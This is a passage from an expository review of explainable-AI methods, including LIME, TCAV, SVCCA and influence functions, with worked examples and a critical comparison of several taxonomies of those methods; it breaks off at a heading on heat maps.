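**The blood flow model** takes its terms from physiology. Arterial spin labelling is an MRI scan that measures blood flow in the brain. The scanner magnetically tags blood in the neck, waits for it to reach the brain and takes an image. Subtracting this from an image without tagging leaves a difference proportional to blood flow. The difference is faint, so clinics average many pairs of images, which makes scans long. *DeepASL* (Ulas, Tetteh et al., 2018) trained a neural network to remove the noise from an average of fewer pairs.

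They converted the difference image into cerebral blood flow (CBF), in millilitres per 100 grams of tissue per minute, with an established formula:

```
              6000 · β · ΔM · e^(PLD/T)
CBF = ─────────────────────────────────────────
       2 · α · T · SI · (1 − e^(−τ/T))
```

- ΔM is the difference image.
- SI is a reference image that sets the scale of brightness.
- β describes how water divides between brain tissue and blood.
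- α is the efficiency of the tagging.
- τ is the duration of the tagging, and PLD is the delay before the image.
- T is the time constant with which the tag fades in the blood.

Every term stands for something a specialist can question. For example, if T is 1.65 seconds and the delay (PLD) is 1.6 seconds, only 38% of the tag remains when the scanner takes the image, so the factor e^(PLD/T) multiplies the measurement by 2.6 to compensate. If the tag fades faster in a particular patient, the specialist knows to correct T.

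Ulas and colleagues used the formula to train the network. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, has two parts:

```
loss = λ · (error in the estimated noise)²
     + (1 − λ) · (error in the resulting blood flow)²
```

With λ at 1, the blood flow term disappears. Reducing λ to 0.2 lowered the average error in blood flow from 1.49 to 1.33 on synthetic data and from 1.42 to 1.37 on real scans. These improvements are small compared with the standard deviations, which ranged from 0.65 to 1.56. The real scans came from only five healthy people.

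The formula makes the network's output meaningful. Ulas and colleagues set blood flow to 65 in grey matter and 20 in white matter in their synthetic data, and a neurologist could compare a result with such values without understanding convolutions. But the formula doesn't explain how the network's layers remove the noise. Tjoa and Guan say it is still unresolved how the network "understands" blood flow. They also warn that a living organ is subject to many other constraints, and that interpreting a model through the one constraint in its loss may overstate that constraint's importance.

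### Feature extraction

Methods in the second category transform data or activations into a smaller set of quantities that carry most of the information. In Tjoa and Guan's hypothetical example, a model predicts heart attacks from 100 features, including diet, job and place of residence. Such a method finds that the strongest predictor is a combination in which diet, exercise and sleep have large weights. The model then seems interpretable because it links heart attacks to habits rather than to where people live.

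**Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds the direction in which data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Suppose two blood measurements each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The first component is their sum and the second is their difference, both suitably scaled, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. A doctor could therefore replace the two measurements with the first component and keep 90% of the variation.

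How informative the first component is depends on what someone wants to know, although Tjoa and Guan describe it as "roughly the most informative feature". PCA ignores the outcome, so if a disease depends on the difference between the two measurements, the first component contains no information relevant to the disease even though it keeps 90% of the variation.

**SVCCA** (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) compares two layers, which may come from different networks. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, start by running the same set of inputs through both. Each neuron then has a list of activations, one for each input. The method has two steps:

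1. It uses singular value decomposition, the calculation behind PCA, to keep the directions that together explain 99% of the variation in each layer. The rest is mostly noise.
2. It uses canonical correlation analysis to find the combination of neurons in one layer that correlates best with a combination in the other. It then looks for further pairs of combinations that don't correlate with the earlier ones. The average of the correlations measures how similar the layers are.

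An invented example shows why combinations matter. Four pictures show an animal with ears and a tail, with ears only, with a tail only, and with neither. One network has a neuron for ears and a neuron for tails. Another has a neuron for the sum of those two features and a neuron for their difference.

| Picture | Ears | Tail | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ears only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
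| tail only | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No neuron in the first network correlates with a neuron in the second by more than 0.71. But (sum + difference)/2 is exactly "ears", and (sum − difference)/2 is exactly "tail". SVCCA would report two correlations of 1, which means both layers contain the same information.

Raghu and colleagues applied the method to networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they restricted the output of a 512-neuron layer to its 25 most important SVCCA directions, without retraining, the network was almost as accurate as before. They needed far more than 25 individual neurons to match this accuracy, whether they chose the neurons at random or by highest activation. The useful directions were also spread over many neurons. Even 100 neurons chosen to match the first 20 directions gave lower accuracy than the directions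 themselves.

**t-SNE** (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) draws the two-dimensional plots from the previous section. In one application that Tjoa and Guan describe, a layer has 4,096 neurons, so each image corresponds to a list of 4,096 activations. t-SNE calculates which lists are close together, then moves points, one for each image, around a flat surface until images with similar lists are near each other. Pictures of dogs, for example, end up near each other.

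Tjoa and Guan call this clustering, but t-SNE only gives each image a position, and the reader decides where one group ends and another begins. The method is designed to preserve neighbours rather than long distances, so a wide gap between two groups of points doesn't necessarily mean that the network treats them as very different.

Tjoa and Guan concede that extracting the "significant" features with these methods sometimes leaves researchers with another combination of high-dimensional vectors, and that the interpretation "may stay as mathematical artifact". The heart attack example avoids this problem because its 100 features already had names. Neurons have no names, so a combination of 512 of them has no name either. Raghu and colleagues can say that 25 directions are enough to classify the photographs, but not what those directions represent.

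Some transformations produce components that already have names. Tjoa and Guan mention Fourier analysis, which breaks a recording of brain activity into frequencies. Each component shows how much of one frequency the recording contains, and a neurologist can relate this to the patient's condition.

An unnamed result can still be useful to an engineer. Using SVCCA, Raghu and colleagues found that the layers nearest the input settle into their final form first. They therefore stopped updating those layers partway through training. This saved computation and, in their tests, made the networks more accurate on new data. Tjoa and Guan hope such methods will one day help researchers reorganise a black box from within, but they describe this as high-risk research without a real-life application.

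### Sensitivity

Tjoa and Guan group methods based on gradients, perturbations and local neighbourhoods under "sensitivity". These methods change something and measure the response.

A gradient is the simplest example, but a reader has to know which quantity was differentiated. Tjoa and Guan describe an "explanation vector", which is the gradient of the probability that the input does *not* belong to the predicted class. A positive value for headache therefore means that a stronger headache makes the predicted diagnosis less likely. Most saliency methods use the opposite sign, so a doctor used to those would think the headache supported the diagnosis.

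**Influence functions** change the training data instead of the input. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, use them to trace a prediction back to the examples the model learned from. The method estimates how the trained weights θ would change if one example counted slightly more:

```
dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ · ∇L(example)
```

Here ε is the extra weight on the example, and ∇L is the gradient of the model's loss on that example. H contains the second derivatives of the average loss, which describe how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. In directions where the loss curves sharply, a single example can't move the weights far.

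For example, a model might predict the length of a hospital stay with a single number θ, the average of past stays. If four patients stayed 1, 2, 3 and 10 days, θ is 4. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for the last patient is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula gives dθ/dε = 6. Removing the last of the four patients means setting ε to −1/4, so the formula predicts that θ will change by −1.5, to 2.5. The true average without that patient is 2.

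The formula is wrong here because it extrapolates linearly from the effect of a tiny change, and a quarter of the data isn't tiny. With thousands of patients, the error would usually be negligible. In a large network, the problem is the size of H, which has a row and a column for every weight. A million weights would mean a trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate.

A second step converts the change in weights into a change in one prediction. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that the model would be less confident in its prediction without the training example, and a negative score means that it would be more confident. The reader can look at the selected examples, which may be ordinary sentences, even though the calculation that selected them is among the hardest in the survey.

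**LIME** imitates a model near a single input. Its general idea appeared earlier, and the full objective is:

```
explanation(x) = argmin over g in G of  L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L = Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²
```

- f is the model to be explained, and x is the input.
- G is the set of simple models that LIME may choose from, such as weighted sums, and g is one of them.
- z is an altered version of the input. z′ is the same version written as ones and zeros, with a 1 for each part that is still present.
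- π(z) is larger when z is close to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
- L adds up the squared differences between the two models' outputs, each multiplied by π(z).
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the main version of LIME, it is zero for up to K features and infinite for more than K.

For example, suppose the earlier model, which outputs 1 if a patient has a headache or sneezes, is given a patient who does both. Let D² be the number of deleted symptoms, and choose σ so that each deletion halves the weight. LIME normally draws random samples, but here it can use each of the four combinations once. The best-fitting weighted sum is 0.44 + 0.33 × headache + 0.33 × sneeze.

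| Headache | Sneeze | Weight π | Model f | Weighted sum g | π · (f − g)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.049 |

Each symptom has an importance of 0.33. The importance was 0.5 when all four combinations counted equally, and it falls to 0.09 if each deletion instead cuts the weight to a tenth. The patient and the model are the same in all three cases, and only the width of the neighbourhood differs. A bar chart wouldn't show the width, but someone who knows the formula would ask for it.

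The penalty can matter as much as the width. If K is 1, LIME must leave out one of the symptoms, even though the model treats them identically.

In the survey's version of the formula, Tjoa and Guan mistakenly write f(x) where Ribeiro and colleagues have f(z). Taken literally, this version compares every altered record with the model's output for the original record, so a constant would fit perfectly and every symptom would have an importance of zero. They also give Euclidean distance as an example of π, which would give the most weight to the records furthest from the original. Readers can find and correct errors like these because the method is written as a formula.

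Ribeiro and colleagues name two weaknesses of LIME. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully, although LIME can measure how well the sum fits the samples. The parts of the input that LIME switches on and off may also be unable to explain the prediction. For example, no patch of a photograph can explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone covers the whole picture.

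**TCAV** (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how sensitive a model is to an idea that a person chooses. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, contrasts this with maps of important pixels, which don't relate a prediction to an abstract concept. A user of TCAV could ask whether the concept "woman" mattered when a model labelled people as doctors. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, demonstrate the method with stripes and zebras:

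1. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one of their tests, 30 pictures for each concept were enough.
2. The program runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer.
3. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The boundary between them is a flat surface called a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three.
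4. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector.
5. For each zebra picture, the program calculates how the zebra score changes when the activations move slightly in that direction. This rate is the directional derivative, the product of the score's gradient and the concept vector.
6. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the rate is positive.

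Suppose a layer has two neurons and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one zebra picture is (2, −1), the rate is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. If three more pictures have rates of 1.4, 0.3 and −0.2, three of the four rates are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score uses only the signs of the rates, so 0.3 counts as much as 1.4.

Training on even a meaningless set of pictures produces a concept vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They reject concepts whose average score doesn't differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an image network, this test removed a misleading result in which dots seemed important for recognising zebras.

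They also examined a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. At level 1, the model was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher level, and it often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1. TCAV helped her find the problem, but the network, unlike the additive pneumonia model, has no separate terms that she could edit.

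Kim and colleagues call TCAV a global method because its score covers a whole class rather than one picture. Tjoa and Guan reply that one could also view it as local, since each score applies to one class, not the whole dataset.

### Optimisation

An optimisation method searches for whatever maximises or minimises some quantity. Tjoa and Guan include two quite different kinds of search in this category.

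Some optimisation methods optimise the explanation. LIME searches for a model that balances simplicity with accuracy near the input, and MUSE makes a similar trade-off when it chooses a rule set. Others optimise an input. Activation maximisation, from the previous section, finds an image that strongly activates a neuron. The basic calculation doesn't reward images that people can understand, and Tjoa and Guan note that interpretability therefore depends on someone looking at the result.

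Methods that optimise an explanation for simplicity can seem to guarantee that people will understand it. Tjoa and Guan write that LIME maximises interpretability when it minimises Ω, its measure of an explanation's complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues are more careful and say that Ω measures complexity "as opposed to interpretability". A list of three symptoms has the same Ω as a list of three unexplained laboratory codes, but most patients could understand only the symptoms. Researchers who optimise for simplicity therefore still need to test the explanations on people.

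### Do the four categories share a principle?

Tjoa and Guan's principle that these methods require an extra step of mathematical understanding doesn't fit all of them. A curve of risk against age requires no more mathematics than a heat map, and the relevance rules behind many heat maps are harder to follow than a linear model.

The names of the categories also refer to different things:

| Category | What the name describes |
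|---|---|
| Pre-defined models | the form of a model |
| Feature extraction | the kind of result |
| Sensitivity | an operation and the response to it |
| Optimisation | a way of finding an answer |

Because Tjoa and Guan's categories overlap, closely related methods can be placed in different ones. Linear probes and TCAV both train a linear classifier on a layer's activations. With a probe, the researcher looks at the classifier's error, while TCAV uses the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Kim and colleagues also use the accuracy of their TCAV classifiers as a probe, to estimate where in a network a concept appears. Yet Tjoa and Guan put probes under pre-defined models and TCAV under sensitivity.

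Optimisation is the weakest of the four categories. Fitting a linear model, training a probe and arranging a t-SNE map all involve optimisation, so the label excludes very little. In Tjoa and Guan's summary table, the optimisation row contains only methods that they also list elsewhere, and their overview figure of the mathematical half omits the category. They also treat sensitivity inconsistently, as a separate category in the general part of the survey but as a subdivision of feature extraction in the medical part.

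The argument for examining assumptions therefore supports reading the formulas more than it supports these four labels. The assumptions belong to individual methods, and two methods in the same category may make different ones:

| Method | An assumption that someone can check |
|---|---|
| Additive model | Features contribute separately, except where the model has an interaction term. |
| Blood flow formula | The constants, such as the rate at which the tag fades, are right for this patient. |
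| SVCCA | Linear combinations of neurons capture what the layers have in common. |
| Influence function | The effect of removing an example is proportional to the effect of a tiny change in its weight. |
| LIME | A weighted sum imitates the model well near this input. |
| TCAV | A flat boundary separates the concept's examples from random ones. |

The last three are all sensitivity methods, which change something and measure the response. An engineer who knows only that label still has to find out whether a method changes the training data, the input or the activations, and how large a change its formula can handle.

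## Why one method falls into several categories, and the case for several labels

Tjoa and Guan list several methods more than once in the tables that summarise their survey. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input, appears under saliency, sensitivity and optimisation, and Grad-CAM appears under saliency and sensitivity. They remark that much interpretability research spans several of their subcategories. But someone who uses the tables to find a method needs to know whether a second entry reflects a real feature of the method or only a weakness in the categories.

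### Double entries in Tjoa and Guan's tables

The tables give many methods a mechanism as well as a category. Saliency methods work by decomposition (dividing the output among the parts of the input), by sensitivity or by something else, and signal methods work by inversion or optimisation. But sensitivity and optimisation are also categories in the mathematical half of the scheme. A method that produces a heat map by perturbing the input therefore has sensitivity as its mechanism in one table and as its category in the other.

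LIME's three entries are all correct, since it returns importance values, gets them by altering the input, and searches for the simple model that fits best. Grad-CAM's entries are harder to reconcile. The first table groups it with the decomposition methods, like its predecessor CAM, but Tjoa and Guan also count it as a sensitivity method because it weights the feature maps by gradients. Integrated gradients, a saliency method explained below, has a third entry under "invariance". That heading covers requirements for explanations rather than a kind of method. One such requirement is that two networks with identical outputs for every input should get identical importance values.

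MUSE has the most entries. Given a model, its predictions and features chosen by the user, it searches for a short set of rules that closely imitate the model and rarely contradict each other.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two rule sets imitate a model that has classified 100 patients.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 2 | 6 |
| Patients for whom the rules disagree with the model | 12 | 5 |
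| Patients who get contradictory rules | 0 | 4 |

A simple score could add up the disagreements and contradictions, plus a fixed penalty for each rule, with the lowest total winning. With a penalty of 2 per rule, set A wins with a total of 16 against set B's 21. With a penalty of 0.5, set B wins with 12 against set A's 13. The user sees only the winning rules, not the penalty that determined them.

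Tjoa and Guan list MUSE under verbal methods, optimisation, sensitivity and, in a row called "MUSE with LIME", saliency. The first two fit because MUSE outputs rules and selects them through a search. The sensitivity entry is hard to justify, because their discussion of sensitivity doesn't mention MUSE and they don't describe MUSE as making small changes to an input. In the combined row, only LIME meets their definition of saliency, since a rule set doesn't assign a value to each part of an input.

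### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Speith found this overlap throughout the eleven papers he compared, which he chose as representative rather than through a systematic search. He sorted the papers into four approaches and suggested who would benefit from each.

Samek and Müller (2019) classify methods mainly by their functioning, meaning how they extract information from a model. Some methods perturb the input, others use the model's structure, for instance through gradients, and "meta-explanations" aggregate explanations from other methods. Speith adds two categories from a 2020 taxonomy by Arrieta and colleagues: modifying the model's architecture and extracting examples. He recommends classifying by functioning to people who want to develop new methods, since it shows them which techniques already exist.

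McDermid and colleagues (2021) classify methods by result, as feature importance, surrogate models or examples. Speith thinks this suits people picking a method for an application, because they usually know what kind of explanation their users need. In his view, users can often understand examples and importance values quickly, whereas surrogate models are for people with a solid background in machine learning.

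Five of the eleven papers, including the one by Vilone and Longo, classify each method along several conceptual dimensions, with a separate label for each. The core dimensions are stage (built-in or post hoc), applicability (model-agnostic or model-specific) and scope (local or global). Speith recommends this approach for a solid overview of the field and for interdisciplinary work, because researchers can add whatever dimensions they need.

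The remaining four papers, by Arrieta and colleagues, Minh and colleagues, Angelov and colleagues (2021), and Belle and Papantonis (2021), use mixed classifications. They first separate built-in from post hoc methods, then split the post hoc ones into model-agnostic and model-specific. At the lowest level, they have roughly the same four groups: explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Arrieta and colleagues add further groups for model-specific methods, such as architecture modification.

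Speith considers the mixed approach best for newcomers because it combines the main distinctions and covers many methods. Later in the paper, though, he advises caution because the diagrams show the four lowest groups side by side, as if they were equally important and a method could belong to only one of them. LIME belongs to all four, since it fits a simpler model, rates features, often shows the ratings as a picture and explains a single prediction. Newcomers are the readers least likely to notice this overlap, which weakens the case for recommending the approach to them.

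None of the recommendations comes from a test with readers. Two of the approaches are each based on a single paper, so the four groups show the range of possible designs better than they show how common each design is.

### How the taxonomies classify the same methods

Speith then compared how five taxonomies classify seven popular methods, including SHAP, counterfactual explanations and DeepLIFT. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would alter the output, for example, "without the headache, the model would not have predicted flu". DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input and passes the differences back through the layers.

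| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller | Vilone and Longo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | surrogate model | simplification | feature importance (perturbation) | surrogates | mixed |
| SHAP | feature-oriented | feature relevance | feature importance (perturbation) | – | numerical |
| Integrated gradients | – | feature relevance | feature importance (gradient) | local perturbations | visual |
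| DeepLIFT | – | feature relevance | feature importance (perturbation) | leveraging structure | visual |
| LRP | pixel-based | – | – | leveraging structure | visual |
| TCAV | concept model | – | – | meta-explanation | numerical |
| Counterfactuals | – | local | example-based | – | – |

McDermid and colleagues classify DeepLIFT as a perturbation method and integrated gradients as a gradient method. Samek and Müller classify DeepLIFT as a gradient method and integrated gradients as a perturbation method. Working through the calculation shows that both classifications are defensible, although one looks like a mistake at first.

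Integrated gradients averages the gradients at small steps between a baseline input and the real input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. Suppose a model's output equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything larger. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, which wrongly suggests that the input doesn't matter. Between a baseline of 0 and the input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives an importance of 1, which equals the rise in output from the baseline.

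The method therefore both uses gradients and evaluates the model at altered inputs. DeepLIFT also combines an altered input, its reference, with the network's internal structure. Both labels are defensible for both methods, and each pair of researchers emphasised a different component.

The labels for TCAV, which measures how sensitive a model is to a concept chosen by the user, describe different things. "Concept model" describes the subject of the explanation, while "meta-explanation" probably refers to the last step, which combines the results for many pictures into one score. For counterfactuals, "local" describes how much of the model the explanation covers, and "example-based" describes what the reader receives. Speith points out that Belle and Papantonis list counterfactuals as local explanations in their overview but discuss them in the section on simplification.

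Some of the disagreements are only differences in wording. "Feature-oriented", "feature relevance" and "feature importance" are three names for the same idea, so the first three taxonomies agree about SHAP. In the row for LIME, "surrogate model", "simplification" and "surrogates" also name one idea.

### What better design could remove

Much of the overlap arises because a single list mixes categories from different dimensions. LRP, for example, is pixel-based, uses the network's structure and produces a visual output. These labels describe which parts of the input receive values, how the calculation works and what the reader sees, so all three can be true. Putting the categories on separate dimensions removes this source of overlap.

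Researchers could also avoid inconsistent names, but they would need to agree on terms rather than draw a better diagram. Speith is more concerned about misleading names than about near-synonyms. In these taxonomies, "explanation by simplification" means building a simpler model that imitates the original and leaves it unchanged, but the name suggests that the original itself was simplified.

No redesign of a taxonomy will give every method a single category, because many methods have several stages. LIME, for example, perturbs an input, fits a surrogate model and reads importance values from the surrogate. A taxonomy can handle this by allowing more than one label per method or by labelling each stage. Speith has this difficulty too. He removes "surrogates" from Samek and Müller's list of functionings because a surrogate is a product, for example of perturbation. But he keeps meta-explanation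 on the list, while conceding in a footnote that it could also be called a product.

The final cause is that developers can display the same output in several ways, as with the flu list that could become a chart, a highlighted record or a sentence. A fixed format label for the method will then be wrong for some of the software that uses it. To address this, Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, ask people who describe a method to state whether they mean the theoretical algorithm, an implementation or a mixture of the two. The difference can matter beyond the display, since implementations often lose abilities that the algorithm has. For example, counterfactuals suit a dialogue in which a user asks about one change after another, but a program may show only one fixed statement.

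Taxonomies can also be wrong. Those of Angelov and colleagues and of Belle and Papantonis include no visual or local explanations among model-specific methods, and Speith sees no basis for this omission. Grad-CAM is model-specific because it needs a convolutional network, visual because it draws a heat map, and local because the map is for one image.

### Labelling a method on several dimensions

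Speith's solution is to combine the approaches. He keeps stage, applicability and scope as dimensions and adds functioning, result and output format, with problem type and input data as extras. A method can have several labels on the same dimension. For example, the result of LIME is labelled as both a surrogate model and feature relevance.

Some categories in the combined scheme overlap. Speith adds "arguments" and "model" to Vilone and Longo's five output formats. He explains that an argument presents the features for and against a decision and can be visual, textual or numerical, so "argument" is a kind of content that could appear in several of the other formats. "Model" partly repeats "surrogate model" from the result dimension.

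Counterfactuals and TCAV, which previously shared no label, now both come under feature relevance. Speith admits that they concern different kinds of features. A counterfactual refers to inputs the model already has, while TCAV uses a new concept defined by the user, such as stripes. He suggests subcategories to separate the two kinds.

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) has a similar design but draws on a much larger collection. Schwalbe and Finzel gathered terms from more than 70 surveys, merged the synonyms and applied the resulting taxonomy to more than 50 methods. The taxonomy follows the steps of building an explanation system, from defining the problem through choosing a method to measuring its quality. They separate the type of information an explanation contains from how it is presented, and consider the two mostly independent.

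They also add a dimension that Speith's scheme lacks, the *object* of an explanation. A method may explain how a model processes an input, how it represents the world internally, how training changed it, how uncertain it is, or what the data look like. The object distinguishes methods that otherwise seem similar. LIME and TCAV both measure importance, but LIME describes how the model processes one input, while TCAV looks for a concept in a layer's activations.

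The table below labels four methods from earlier sections. The functioning and result categories are mainly Speith's, the objects are Schwalbe and Finzel's, and the formats are Vilone and Longo's.

| | LIME | Grad-CAM | TCAV | Activation maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tjoa and Guan's categories** | saliency, sensitivity, optimisation | saliency, sensitivity | sensitivity | signal, optimisation |
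| **Stage** | post hoc | post hoc | post hoc | post hoc |
| **Access needed** | inputs and outputs | activations and gradients | activations and gradients | activations and gradients |
| **Scope** | one prediction | one prediction | one class | part of the model, for any input |
| **Functioning** | perturbation | leveraging structure | leveraging structure, meta-explanation | leveraging structure |
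| **Result** | surrogate model, feature relevance | feature relevance | relevance of a concept | generated example |
| **Object** | processing | processing | inner representation | inner representation |
| **Usual format** | mixed | visual | numeric | visual |

When a method has two labels in the first row, each label usually corresponds to a single entry in a different row. For LIME, "saliency" corresponds to feature relevance and "sensitivity" to perturbation. Leaving out a row for optimisation loses little information, because a great many methods optimise something.

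The separate rows also help with practical questions. A hospital that can send records to a vendor's model but can't look inside it can use only LIME out of the four methods. The labels "saliency" and "sensitivity" wouldn't show this, because both apply to LIME and Grad-CAM alike. A developer who wants to know what a layer has learned would start from the row for the object and find TCAV and activation maximisation, even though one returns a score and the other an image.

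Finer categories can also settle some disputes, such as whether TCAV is global or local. Sokol and Flach have a middle category, "cohort", for explanations of a subgroup, and TCAV's scores for a single class fit it well.

Giving a method several labels doesn't guarantee that each label is correct. Schwalbe and Finzel say that partial dependence plots, which average a model's predictions as one feature varies, show a feature's global influence. They call ICE (individual conditional expectation) plots the local equivalent. But in their summary table, ICE has a tick for "global" and partial dependence doesn't. They also list TCAV's presentation as visual, whereas Vilone and Longo classify it as numeric. With separate labels, a reader can find and correct such an entry without moving the method to another branch of the taxonomy.

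### How many labels are too many

Sokol and Flach propose the most detailed scheme, a fact sheet with 36 numbered properties in five groups, and they fill one in for LIME as an example.

| Group | Number of properties | Example of a question to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 9 | Which kinds of model and data does the method work with? |
| Operational | 10 | How much background knowledge do its users need? |
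| Usability | 11 | Can a person act on the explanation? |
| Safety | 4 | How much does it reveal about the training data? |
| Validation | 2 | Did anyone test it with users or in synthetic experiments? |

Some of these properties matter a great deal in practice but have no place in Speith's scheme. One is how much an explanation reveals, which a method's format and mathematical category don't show either. Schwalbe and Finzel include whether an explanation contains sensitive details such as names, and Sokol and Flach ask more broadly what it reveals about the training data and the model. For example, a doctor might like an explanation that shows similar patients, but if the model classifies each new patient by comparing them with the nearest records in its training data, the explanation can reveal those records to anyone who sees it. A counterfactual for a decision tree can reveal the exact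 threshold at which a bank approves a loan, and Sokol and Flach suggest blurring it with phrases such as "slightly more".

Speith objects that a list as long as Sokol and Flach's 36 properties loses the overview that people expect from a taxonomy. The number of possible combinations supports his objection. His own scheme has three options for stage and applicability together, two for scope, seven for output format, four for functioning and three for result. Even with one label per dimension, this makes 3 × 2 × 7 × 4 × 3 = 504 combinations. If each of Sokol and Flach's properties had just two possible values, there would be about 69 billion.

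The properties on the fact sheet aren't independent either. Four of the usability properties concern whether an explanation fits what the user already believes, contains something new, has the right complexity and is personalised. Sokol and Flach write that a system needs some model of the user's knowledge to achieve most of these. A method without such a model will therefore do badly on several properties for the same reason.

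Speith acknowledges that Sokol and Flach set out to describe methods in detail, not to give an overview of the field, so criticizing the loss of overview partly faults them for something they didn't attempt. He mainly replies that nobody has to look at all the dimensions at once. He considers his own scheme detailed enough for most purposes without being overwhelming, and he proposes a searchable database for everything else. A psychologist, for example, could filter by result and output format and ignore the other dimensions. He also suggests a decision tree of questions for people who don't know which dimensions they need.

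This answers the objection for readers, because a filter shows a few methods at a time however many labels each has. But whoever maintains the database has to label each new method on every dimension, and the experts in Speith's comparison couldn't agree on how to classify DeepLIFT. A small set of clearly defined dimensions is therefore easier to keep accurate than a complete set. The longer fact sheet makes more sense for the two or three methods an organisation is seriously considering.

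### Categories derived from formal theory

Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, argue that existing taxonomies rely mainly on subjective preferences, and they try to derive the categories from mathematics. They use category theory, which describes processes by their inputs, their outputs and the ways they can be connected. An explainer in this framework is a process of the following form:

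```
explainer: input × parameters → prediction × explanation
```

The × sign means "together with". An ordinary model has the same form but returns no explanation. The familiar categories then depend on what the explainer receives as its input:

| Kind of explainer | Input |
|---|---|
| Model-agnostic | the model's inputs and outputs |
| Model-specific | the model's inputs, outputs and parameters |
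| Post hoc | the inputs, outputs and parameters of a trained model |
| Intrinsic | entries from a dataset |
| Forward | data and the model's parameters |
| Backward | data and the gradient of the model's loss with respect to its parameters |

Barbiero and colleagues classify LIME as both post hoc and model-agnostic, but their definitions rule this out. A post hoc explainer receives the same three inputs as a model-specific one, including the model's parameters, which a model-agnostic explainer doesn't receive. Barbiero and colleagues could fix this by letting a post hoc explainer ignore some of its inputs.

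The definition of backward explainers doesn't fit Grad-CAM, which is given as an example of one. The gradient in Grad-CAM measures how a class score responds to a layer's activations, and it involves neither the loss nor the parameters.

The theory also doesn't determine which category a method belongs to. Barbiero and colleagues include ACE (automatic concept-based explanations) among the model-agnostic methods, but Schwalbe and Finzel don't. They describe ACE as grouping candidate concepts by their activations inside the network, which requires access to the model's internals.

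The framework is more useful for comparing the content of explanations. Barbiero and colleagues distinguish *syntactic* explanations, which are sentences in some formal language, from *semantic* ones, which give the symbols of that language a concrete meaning. "It flies and is not an animal, therefore it is a plane" is syntactic when written in logical notation. They class a Grad-CAM heat map and a LIME bar chart as semantic, and show that both correspond to sentences of the same simple kind. The sentence for a heat map lists the salient pixels, and the sentence for a bar chart lists the relevant features:

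```
Grad-CAM:  Salient(pixel 1) ∧ Salient(pixel 2) ∧ …
LIME:      Relevant(headache) ∧ Relevant(sneeze)
```

If there are as many pixels as features, a program can translate one kind of explanation into the other. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the two have the same expressive power, even though the calculations and the pictures differ. They add that user studies comparing displays measure how well people understand the display, not what the explanation can express.

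This gives a formal reason to keep output format on a separate dimension from result, as Speith does. But the shared sentences contain very little information. The LIME sentence above keeps only the names of two symptoms from the flu list, so a doctor who needs to know how strongly each one counted, or what counted against flu, would have to look at the numbers.

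## Does the form of an explanation change what people understand?

Sorting methods by display helps a hospital choose one only if the display changes what its staff understand or do. Researchers have measured this in several ways that don't always agree. A doctor might prefer the bar chart of the flu list to the sentence, predict the model's output for the next patient, diagnose more patients correctly with the chart than without it, or notice when the model is wrong and ignore it. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Hase and colleagues (2020), who found that people's preferences among explanations did not correlate with how well they could predict the model.

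When Tjoa and Guan wrote their survey, many researchers had measured none of these things, so the column for human studies in their tables has gaps. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) criticizes many researchers for taking the interpretability of rules for granted. According to Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, most researchers still rely on automated measures because user studies are too expensive. The human-studies column also doesn't show what the researchers measured, which for heat maps was often something other than understanding.

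### What people see in heat maps

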